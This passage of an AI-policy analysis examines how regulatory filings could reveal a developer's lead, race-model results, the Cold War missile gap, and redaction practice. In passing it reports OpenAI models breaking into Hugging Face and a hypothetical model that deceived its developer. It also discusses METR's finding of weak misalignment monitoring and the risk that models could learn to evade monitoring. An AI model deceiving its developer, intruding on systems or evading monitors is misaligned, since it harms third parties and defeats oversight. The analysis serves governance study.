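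Filings have some advantages over other sources. A company has more reason to be accurate in a report to its regulator than in an internal chat, because the regulator can penalise false statements. An intelligence service could use a filing to check a rumour from an employee. The AI Office's records may also cover several developers in a similar format, whereas a spy inside one company learns mainly about that company.

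The state summaries would probably add little to what a major intelligence service could learn from the developers themselves. The AI Office's full reports and forecasts could add much more, especially if the service had a good source in one company and needed to know how far ahead or behind the others were.

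## Would knowing the lead precisely make a race more dangerous?

In formal models of technology races, knowing a rival's exact position makes the race more dangerous under some conditions and safer under others. The usual worry is that a developer who sees a close race may cut safety work to win it. But a developer that can see it is far ahead has time to be careful, and one that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

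### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins.

Only the winner's safety affects whether there is a disaster. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A successful winner gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0, where teams do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

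The maximum capability determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by taking risks. Abandoning all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score. That will rarely change the winner if capabilities range up to 10, but it often will if they range up to 0.5.

Suppose two teams have capabilities (c) of 1.2 and 0.9, and enmity (e) is 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice of safety is c ÷ (1 + e), which is 0.8 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower. The leader wins by 0.4 to 0.3, with a 20% chance of disaster.

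Now suppose both teams know both capabilities. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.8, the follower could win by choosing anything below 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while losing would be worth only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.6. To win, the follower would now have to go below 0.3, and it gets 0.3 by losing, so it has no reason to try. Because the leader wins with a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the chance of disaster doubles from 20% to 40%.

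The result reverses if the follower's capability is only 0.6. With private knowledge, the leader still chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk remains 20%. With public knowledge, the leader knows the follower is too far behind to gain by skipping precautions, so the leader takes full precautions and the risk falls to zero. In general, the leader's safety level under public knowledge equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

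Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, since a team that does not know even its own capability cannot tell whether cutting safety would help. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on enmity and maximum capability. At an enmity of 1, public knowledge is never safer than private knowledge. At an enmity of 0.5, it is safer when the maximum capability is below about 1.67.

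When capabilities vary widely, the race is safer if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. If teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will also take risks when they are close in capability.

Armstrong and his co-authors thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers who can now predict a model's pretraining loss from its compute are much less ignorant. The realistic choice is between the last two columns, and the model provides no general argument for secrecy in that comparison.

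The number of competitors can matter more than what they know. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk is 60% if teams know nothing and about 67% in the other two cases.

### Adding luck

In this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption. They keep capability, safety and enmity but give the weaker of two states some chance of winning. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability:

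e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 in k gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 10. The earlier model is the case in which m is infinite.

The conclusion changes when luck plays a role. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge.

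A visible close race is dangerous because each side expects that a small cut in safety will win it the race. When luck plays a larger part, the same cut adds less to the chance of winning, and both sides quickly become more careful. When each side knows only its own strength, much of the risk comes from weak states that expect to be behind, and their behaviour changes more slowly as luck increases.

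Even in a race without luck, openness may add very little risk. For the enmity and maximum capability in that simulation, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is private or public.

It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new AI models are. But a developer that leads by a few weeks has so far gained little more than a few weeks with the best model. This would change if AI accelerated the leader's research so much that a small lead kept growing. Public knowledge of a close race would then be much more dangerous than it is now.

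Both models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. But a developer can cause harm without winning, as when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. When Emery-Xu and his co-authors made the risk depend on the loser's precautions too, it rose whether knowledge was private, public or absent, because each state bore the full burden of its own precautions but received less of the benefit.

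### What rivals might do about a visible gap

People in a laboratory race seem to respond to their position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more right away, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied the race would suffer a setback. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

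The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would behave more safely than those facing 60%, but found no significant difference. Further analysis of 338 participants showed that an opponent's unsafe choice in one round raised a player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next by about 80%. If both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead lowered those odds by about a quarter.

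The second result is fragile. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it was slightly reversed for players who had just made an unsafe choice. Every group also knew the players' positions, so the experiment shows how people react to a known gap, but not whether they would behave better without knowing it.

A follower that learns it is far behind may give up. Earlier research reviewed in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) suggests that firms sometimes reveal their progress to push risk-averse competitors out of a race. Their exit would reduce the pressure on the leader to hurry, but it would also give the leader more market power.

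Governments may be less willing to give up the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a model to suggest that this depends on how hostile the rivals are. In the model, a moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a very hostile one that is close behind may cut corners for a chance to overtake.

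A follower could also try to slow the leader down. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite a model of nuclear proliferation by Bas and Coe, in which a strong state gets imperfect signals about a weaker state's weapons programme. The estimated time until the weapon is ready predicts a preventive attack better than the programme's existence does. If governments think about AI the same way, a forecast of when a developer will reach a dangerous capability could give them a stronger reason for sabotage than knowing that it is trying to.

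But rivals who know the gap can also bargain over it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact works only if the gap falls within a certain range. Two governments with very different estimates of the gap might not be able to agree on terms.

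The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States, but not by much, and the Americans hurried and launched their own four months later. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden and built six bombs without setting off a race with its neighbours.

Secrecy helped drive the race for the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The American government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

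### Hidden progress makes it harder to slow down

Precise knowledge may be most useful when developers would prefer to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances more slowly than that maximum. Whenever the best model is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

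If the danger is low enough, both firms race. At intermediate levels of danger, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. If the danger is high enough, they can keep pace with safety research even when neither sees what the other is doing.

Secrecy matters at the intermediate levels. Suppose each firm sees the other's model only at release, eight weeks after it was built. A firm that secretly switches to full speed then has eight weeks before its rival can react. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed, the firm gains a lead equal to four weeks of progress at full speed, and keeps it even if the rival then races too.

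The model also gives the longest delay at which both firms can still hold back. For an example with invented figures, suppose that:

- safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed;
- a year of full-speed progress multiplies a firm's own profits by about 2.5 and divides its rival's by about 1.8;
- each firm discounts future profits at a rate of 0.5 a year;
- the rate of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety.

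| Rate of disaster per year | Longest delay at which both firms can hold back |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | None; they race even if they can see each other's progress |
| 0.16 | 5 weeks |
| 0.17 | 10 weeks |
| 0.20 | 25 weeks |
| 0.45 or more | Any delay |

At a rate of 0.16, a six-week delay between building and releasing a model would prevent the firms from holding back, but learning about the model two weeks earlier would let them hold back again. At 0.17, the same two weeks would make no difference. A few weeks matter only within a narrow range of danger levels, and nobody can currently measure the danger precisely enough to know whether developers are in that range.

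Disclosure can reassure a rival only if the rival receives the information, so a confidential filing that only a regulator reads does not reassure it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, embedded in each company, could provide the missing evidence.

Faster news does not always help, but slow news can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an earlier model in which two firms can permanently stop developing, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, both may race until a disaster occurs, because a firm that stopped first would be behind for too long before its rival also stopped.

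The same model then adds the possibility that the rival is irrational and will never stop. Each firm is now tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and the faster news travels, the less a firm loses by waiting. In one example with very little trust, the firms can still agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they cannot. If it takes less than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow. A partial improvement in transparency can therefore be worse than none, but only at certain levels of trust.

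### The missile gap

The United States badly overestimated a rival's lead at the end of the 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then said his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

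Official estimates supported this belief. In February 1960 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. By August they still could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range, according to the US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The agencies relied instead on general ideas about Soviet strategy and production.

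The agencies set out three possible Soviet programmes, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy thought the lowest figure most likely, the Director of Central Intelligence chose the middle one, and the Air Force chose the highest. The Army's intelligence chief complained that the others were exaggerating the threat because they gave too little weight to the failure to find evidence. They all had access to the same reports, so their estimates differed mainly because they made different assumptions about the missing facts.

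Better evidence soon pointed to a smaller Soviet force. Soviet launchers were large and should have been easy to spot in photographs from America's Corona satellites, but according to Military Wiki, none appeared in the ones the new defence secretary examined in January 1961. In September the agencies put the current force at only 10 to 25 launchers, according to the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The Air Force still believed there were about 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the actual numbers for 1961 as 4 Soviet missiles and 40 American ones.

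Even the new estimate was therefore at least two and a half times too high, but it was accurate enough to show that the supposed deficit was a large American lead. This shows how ignorance can lead a government to assume the worst. Emery-Xu and his co-authors argue that the United States might not have built up its missiles so dangerously if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few it had.

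That is harder to prove, because the correction did not stop the build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the false belief helped establish patterns that lasted throughout the Cold War. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, maintains that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and puts more weight on the impression that Soviet missile and space successes had made. The CIA was defending its own record, but those successes would plausibly have alarmed Americans whatever the estimates had been.

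The comparison with AI is also limited because the correction was large enough to reverse who appeared to be ahead. The estimate for mid-1961 fell from at least 140 launchers to at most 25. An additional AI filing might narrow the estimate of a lead from two weeks to five days without changing who appears to lead. Launchers are also easier to count than a lead in AI is to measure.

The two sides also differed in how much they knew about each other. In February 1960 the CIA believed that Soviet planners could estimate America's missile programmes from open sources, even without explicit information about them (CIA 1960). The United States published much more about itself than the Soviet Union did, much as American AI developers now produce more regulatory filings about unreleased models than Chinese developers do. The more open side cannot correct its mistakes about its rival by disclosing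 information about itself.

### When a few weeks would change a decision

The race models mostly compare knowing a rival's capability with not knowing it, but a disclosure only narrows the range of plausible estimates. The narrower range matters if it changes what a developer reading the disclosure decides to do.

Suppose a company knows that its competitor is 56 to 70 days ahead in preparing to release a powerful model, with every day in that range equally likely. Skipping its safety testing would save the company 63 days and give it an even chance of releasing first. If a second filing then narrowed the range to 56 to 61 days, the company would know that skipping the tests would let it release first. If the filing instead narrowed the range to 65 to 70 days, the company would know that it would release second even if it skipped them.

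A cautious company would have kept its tests at even odds, so the filing could only make the race more dangerous, by giving the company a reason to drop them. A reckless company would already have dropped its tests, and the only change the filing could cause is for it to keep them, which would make the race safer. If the testing took just three weeks, neither company could overtake its competitor by skipping it, so the extra precision would be useless to both.

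Among real developers, knowing the lead precisely would make a race more dangerous only if several things were true at once. The time a company could save by cutting safety work would have to be about as long as the lead. Being first would have to bring an advantage that outlasts the next release. The company would have to act before the estimate went out of date, and it must not already know the size of the lead from public sources.

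The first condition may well hold between the leading American companies. On Anthropic's index, its best public model and OpenAI's are about one month of progress apart, and Anthropic has held models back for six weeks or more. A company a month behind could in principle overtake by skipping six weeks of testing. The best American and Chinese public models are about three months apart, which is too long to close that way, so a slightly better estimate of that gap would probably affect decisions about chips, spending or espionage more than decisions about testing.

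The second condition is more doubtful. Developers overtake each other regularly, and a company that released a dangerous model to gain two weeks would risk heavy fines and damage to its reputation. If automated research made small leads permanent, the temptation to do so would be much greater.

In a close race, a stolen filing can be more dangerous than a published one, because the thief knows both sides' positions and the other side doesn't realise it. Neither *Racing to the Precipice* nor the model with luck covers this case. In the earlier example with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 when it thinks capabilities are private. A follower that has secretly learned the leader's capability can win by choosing just under 0.5. The risk of disaster is then slightly over 50%, compared with 20% if neither knows the other's capability and 40% if both do. If the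 follower's capability is only 0.6, the theft changes nothing, because the follower would have to give up too much safety to overtake.

Who was harmed would depend on how the rival used the information. If the rival cut its testing, its customers and any outsiders its models attacked would suffer first, and a large enough disaster would affect everyone. Companies have too little reason to prevent such harm because they bear only part of the loss. Sabotage would harm the leader and could endanger its staff, and an attack by one government on another country's data centres could lead to retaliation. If the rival only cut its prices or launched a product earlier, the leader would lose sales, but customers might be better off.

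## How can disclosures be made harder to combine without weakening oversight?

Most of the ways to make AI filings harder to combine are already legal, and some would weaken oversight very little. A developer can send several authorities the same text on the same day and give them all the same approximate dates and quantities. Withholding information weakens oversight more, because the company choosing what to leave out is often the one the missing facts would embarrass.

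### One report for several authorities

California, New York and the EU all collect information about how developers use their own models, but they leave the wording to the developer. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose a single format to suit all three in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The guide covers the threat of a model misbehaving on its own initiative and the threat of an employee misusing or stealing it. For each threat, the developer presents evidence about whether the model or employee has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm.

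If a company files the same summary in each state, an observer can't learn more by comparing versions, and is less likely to mistake the second copy for independent confirmation. Suppose instead that California's summary gives the second quarter as the time when staff first used a model, and New York's places it after a product launch on 20 May. Together, the summaries narrow the date from a three-month period to about six weeks.

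The drawback is that each copy may become more valuable. Suppose a rival wants three facts about an unreleased model, and three offices each have an independent 2% chance of being breached in a given year.

| What the offices hold | Chance that a thief gets at least one fact | Chance that a thief gets all three |
|---|---|---|
| A different fact each | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| All three facts each | 5.9% | 5.9% |
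| The same single fact each | 5.9% | 0% |
| All three facts at one office, none at the others | 2% | 2% |

A common report that contains everything any authority might want is therefore much riskier than separate reports, at least if the offices' security is independent. If one shared flaw would expose all three offices, separate reports lose this advantage, because a thief gets everything either way. Giving every office the same single fact is safest, but then no regulator learns the other two facts.

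A reasonable compromise is for a developer to give everyone the same short text and add detail only for the authority that requires it. The AI Office would still receive its forecasts and six-month plans, but the developer would not copy them into its state summaries. The state laws already allow this because they specify so little about what a summary must contain. New York could also reduce the risk to its copy by requiring its office to weigh security before sharing a summary, a step that is now optional.

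The IAPS guide, by contrast, deliberately asks for more than the legal minimum. For example, a developer would report how much less compute it needs each year to reach a given level of performance, and how its spending on AI for research compares with researchers' salaries. These figures would help both regulators and rivals see whether research is accelerating. Delaney and colleagues put the details of protection against insiders in a confidential annex but leave the research figures in the part they consider more suitable for a public summary. Developers could redact that summary, but it would be simpler to put the research figures in the annex too.

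The guide also calls for an update within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermines the previous safety argument. In the earlier timetable, staff began using a model on 3 May and the developer released it on 19 July. Under the 14-day rule, the state offices would learn about the model by 17 May, nine weeks before its release, instead of by 30 June.

This would be a large gain for oversight, but even someone who cannot open an unscheduled filing, such as an intruder who sees only a log of incoming documents, can learn something from its arrival. The filing's length could also be informative, because Delaney and colleagues recommend longer reports for larger jumps in capability or risk. A developer could instead file a standard form every month, whether or not anything had changed. The offices would then learn about the model on 31 May, two weeks later than under the 14-day rule,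 but the form's arrival would reveal nothing. California lets a developer choose such a schedule, and New York's office could agree to one.

### Federal rules in place of state ones

Both states can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting scheme instead of the state's own. Under the Californian text published by AGORA, the federal standards must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. Either a law or a guidance document can qualify. A developer that declares it will follow the federal scheme and then doesn't violates the state law. California's office must withdraw its approval if the scheme stops meeting the conditions.

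New York sets nearly the same conditions, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also requires a developer to send the state office a copy of each federal report when it sends the original. Both governments would then receive the same report on the same date, instead of two versions with deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days. An observer who obtained both copies would learn no more than from one.

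California does not require a copy, and the federal scheme need not require any report to the state. California's office could therefore stop hearing about incidents unless federal officials chose to inform it. New York's version is better for oversight, and the only added risk is that someone steals the state's copy.

These clauses do not cover internal-use summaries, the state filings most likely to describe an unreleased model. They also refer only to federal rules, so a developer cannot use a European report to meet either state's requirements.

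### Filing and publishing on the same dates

B sent a second notice nine days after the first, which narrowed the possible dates of its training run from a two-week window to five days. A developer can prevent this by sending every report when the earliest one is due. If a serious cybersecurity breach met all three definitions of a reportable incident, the developer would inform California and the AI Office within New York's 72-hour deadline. None of the three authorities would lose anything, and California and the AI Office would learn of the breach sooner.

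However, haste can make reports less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body, warns against setting deadlines as if a company had already found the root cause. A short first report followed by corrections would avoid most of this problem, and both states let developers amend their incident reports.

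Authorities can also publish on fixed dates. If the European Commission added models to its public list only at the start of each quarter, a new entry would not reveal when in the previous three months the developer had sent its notice. The Commission's duty to keep the list up to date would limit how long it could wait between updates.

Longer delays make information less useful to rivals, but also to everyone else. Computer security has an established practice of delayed publication, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes it to inform everyone it could affect. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe both the private notice and the later publication as widely accepted best practice.

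A developer cannot repair a lead during the delay, so the delay would serve to let the information go out of date. The model's release is a convenient time to publish, because much of the secrecy about its existence ends then anyway. A delay counted from first internal use would work less well. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, compared with about six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview. A three-month delay would have revealed GPT-4 before its launch and withheld the date of Mythos Preview's first internal use for weeks after its announcement.

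The rule would also need a time limit for models that are never released to the public, or a developer could keep their dates secret forever. No American law now requires a developer to publish when internal use of a model began, even after release, so such a rule would add to public knowledge.

A delay in publishing a disclosure should not delay the regulator's access to it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, argues that once a model helps to build its successor, oversight either happens or fails to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. If only the public version is late, outside researchers lose time but officials can still act.

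### Summaries for the public and details for regulators

Charnock and colleagues divide what developers should disclose about their internal models into four categories, and match the risks of each with remedies.

| Category | Examples | Risks of disclosure | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Relation to public models, test scores, share of internal computing devoted to them | Reveals strategy or a new pretraining run; may push competitors to speed up | Tell auditors and regulators first and publish later; summarise compute instead of giving exact figures |
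| **Usage** | Tasks, time spent working without human direction, human review of changes to training | Reveals working methods and new uses; attracts criticism | Publish a general description and give trusted outsiders the details |
| **Safety measures** | Monitoring, stress tests, results of misalignment tests | Exposes weaknesses to attackers or misaligned models | Publish general training methods more freely than specific safeguards; transfer sensitive documents securely |
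| **Governance** | Prohibited uses, staff access, reviews of policy | Damages reputation; may discourage companies from examining themselves | Publish a summary and keep outside reviews confidential |

Most of the information about a company's lead is in the first category, and some is in the second. Charnock and colleagues name four disclosures to prioritise if a company will not provide everything: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, what safety measures it has, and how many changes to its training process human experts review. Only the difference in capabilities is directly relevant to a lead. A company could therefore disclose a good deal about safety without helping anyone measure its lead, but a regulator can hardly judge a new model's risks without knowing how capable it is.

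Imprecise descriptions protect a developer only if they are all imprecise in the same way. Suppose a developer reports in one document that a model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in another that it took less than twice as much as its predecessor. If outsiders know that the predecessor took 7 × 10^25 FLOP, they can work out that the new model took between 1.0 and 1.4 × 10^26. Developers can avoid this by using the same fixed ranges in every document, such as those set by legal thresholds or calendar quarters. For a single company, this works better than the random noise used with privacy budgets, because a range can be wide and still true.

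Code names give partial protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses an unreleased model that it calls only "Model 2". The name does not reveal which product the model might become, but the report covers models as of 15 July, so competitors could infer that Model 2 existed by then.

Existing laws allow this division between public and confidential material, and the EU's code of practice is largely built on it. Its main drawback is that the public can't check a summary against the details. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written statement stays on record if somebody later finds it false. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This protects well against lies, but less well against accurate statements that leave the wrong impression.

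### Keeping the details on the premises

A developer could let inspectors read sensitive files at its offices instead of sending them, so that hackers could not steal them from the regulator. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists precautions that other industries take during such visits, including special document rooms, escorts, background checks, accounts that expire automatically and logs of who opened which file. Developers can also limit evaluators' access to what they need for their task.

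This would prevent a thief from collecting several developers' detailed files from government systems, but it would not stop a spy inside the company. Inspectors also remember what they read, and the same paper warns that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an example, since its evaluators studied four developers.

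METR's later work at Anthropic shows that an inspection can give the public a useful estimate while most of the best evidence stays secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks there. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. METR then announced that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3 or three times the earlier rate would not be surprising.

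But METR was there by invitation, so Anthropic could decline its requests, and midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. A regulator with legal powers could require such a check, although it would still have no file to consult when the next report arrived. It could at least keep a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document, to detect whether the developer later altered the text.

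European law already provides for inspection in one setting, since police forces keep the documentation of their own high-risk AI systems on their premises. California and New York require large developers to submit their internal-use summaries. Inspection could therefore supply the evidence behind a summary, but replacing the summary itself would require a change in state law.

Authorities that exchange documents can limit how recipients use them. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use it only for listed safety purposes. Governments could attach similar conditions to a developer's filing. Such conditions would restrain an official who wanted to use the filing for industrial policy, but they wouldn't stop a spy from using it. The Forum also warns that companies will share less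 if sharing triggers a duty to report. That is a good reason not to turn every informal conversation with the AI Office into a formal filing.

### Checking each release against the others

The most direct remedy would be to check each planned publication against what is already public and what other authorities hold. Suppose California reports only one incident for the year, which involved internal use and occurred in the third quarter. New York also reports only one incident, in which a model deceived its developer. Neither report names a company, but if they describe the same event, readers learn that a model used internally deceived its developer between July and September. Searching for news about unreleased models might then identify the company.

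Both states forbid their offices to include anything in these annual reports that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. An office could reasonably interpret this to cover harm from combining disclosures, but neither law requires it to check the other state's report. The White House memorandum by Young more clearly instructs federal agencies to look for such combinations, but the instruction applies to their own publications.

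No single authority can do the whole check because none has all the filings. Confidentiality clauses limit what California's office and the AI Office can share. New York's office has more freedom to share, but it cannot demand the filings that the others hold.

Creating a body with access to everything would solve this problem but create another, because its files would be the most valuable target. The authorities could instead exchange an index that lists what kind of fact each filing contains and how precise it is, without stating the fact itself. If California's index showed that a developer had reported the month when internal use began, New York could avoid publishing the week. The index would also need protection, since an entry about a new model would reveal that the model exists.

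A developer already has all its own filings and could compare them without any change in the law. It would be good at spotting dangerous combinations, but it could not see what its competitors had told the same regulators. It would also have a strong incentive to label too many combinations dangerous, because a company gains little by publishing a fact that makes it look careless, even if no rival could use it.

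Anthropic has tried to automate part of this work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, then had it check whether the draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, so a developer could repeat it before every publication. However, the model was assessing its own maker's account of the risks from models like itself, a conflict of interest disclosed at the start of the review. An outside evaluator with the same access could use a different company's model for a more independent check.

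### What a redaction reveals

California lets a developer redact the documents it must publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy permits. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Delaney and colleagues describe New York's law as substantially identical.

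The duty to explain redactions is valuable because it makes the company commit to a reason that somebody may later test, but the explanation can itself reveal sensitive information. If a developer writes that it has removed "the date on which staff began using an unreleased model", readers learn that such a model exists. The clause would allow something vaguer, such as "details of internal use", but that makes the justification harder to judge. METR had this problem with its November assessment, because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

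Even an unexplained redaction can reveal information. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a developer has an unreleased model much better than its public ones. They expect the developer to redact a certain passage 90% of the time if it has such a model and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The redaction is nine times as likely if the model exists, so seeing it raises their estimate of that chance from 50% to 90%.

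If a developer always redacted the passage, the redaction would reveal nothing and the probability would stay at 50%. The Glomar response works the same way and has the same drawback, because the public learns nothing even when there is nothing to hide. It is also doubtful that California's clause allows this, since it permits only necessary redactions. A more open alternative is a form with the same coarse questions every time, such as whether the developer uses any model internally that is substantially more capable than its public ones. The answer would reveal something about any lead the developer has, but the legislature would decide how much.

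California's clause applies to documents the developer itself must publish. It does not require Anthropic to justify what it removes from an evaluator's report, so METR's right to mention those redactions came from the terms it agreed with Anthropic.

### When secrecy hides more than a lead

Developers can misuse the mosaic argument as easily as governments have. A company that wants to hide weak safeguards can suggest that the details might help a competitor, and readers who haven't seen the details can't tell whether this is true.

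Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them propose redactions and explain them, but not to leave the decision entirely to them. They would argue that only they know which details matter, and they have a good point. A figure about training efficiency might reveal a new method to a rival's engineers, while a regulator would see no reason to protect it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes California's law as trusting companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. But the same approach also relies on government bodies to verify what companies say.

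Two of METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report can be used to test how much the secrecy weakened oversight. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. They used the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models still had limited capabilities. The withheld examples convinced them that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

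Anyone who relied on the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring. The conclusion about risk was the same, but the reason for it was different. The difference matters because safety that depends on effective monitoring may last as models improve, while safety that depends on limited capabilities probably will not.

Anthropic had a respectable reason for withholding specific weaknesses, since future models might learn how to evade the monitoring if the details appeared in search results or training data. Protecting its lead could not have justified withholding them, because they reveal almost nothing about how far ahead Anthropic is. Security researchers would also distrust secrecy as a permanent solution. Hall and colleagues explain that hiding a flaw does not stop an attacker from finding it, so the usual practice is to fix the flaw and then publish it.

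The harder case concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa, the public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

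This is valuable lead information. A rival reading the public version might have guessed 1.5, at which six months would yield nine months of progress at the old pace, compared with almost twelve at 1.97. But the public also had a strong interest in the figure. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The private wording would have alerted readers to that possibility in August, almost three months before METR's review.

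By November, Anthropic had let METR publish METR's own estimate that the pace was about twice what it had been earlier. METR was measuring how fast the models were improving, and AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, so the two figures are not the same. Still, Anthropic evidently accepted that competitors could know roughly how fast it was moving. This weakens the case for having been less candid in August, although the figure may have lost some of its commercial value by November.

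In both reviews, the public learned that something important was missing because an outside reader had seen the full version and could say so. The terms that allowed this were fragile. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. In November it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In March, METR (2026) had received a version of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report that contained only five passages missing from the public one. The reports covered different subjects, so this does not prove that Anthropic is becoming more secretive. Bot Mutiny notes METR's admission that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

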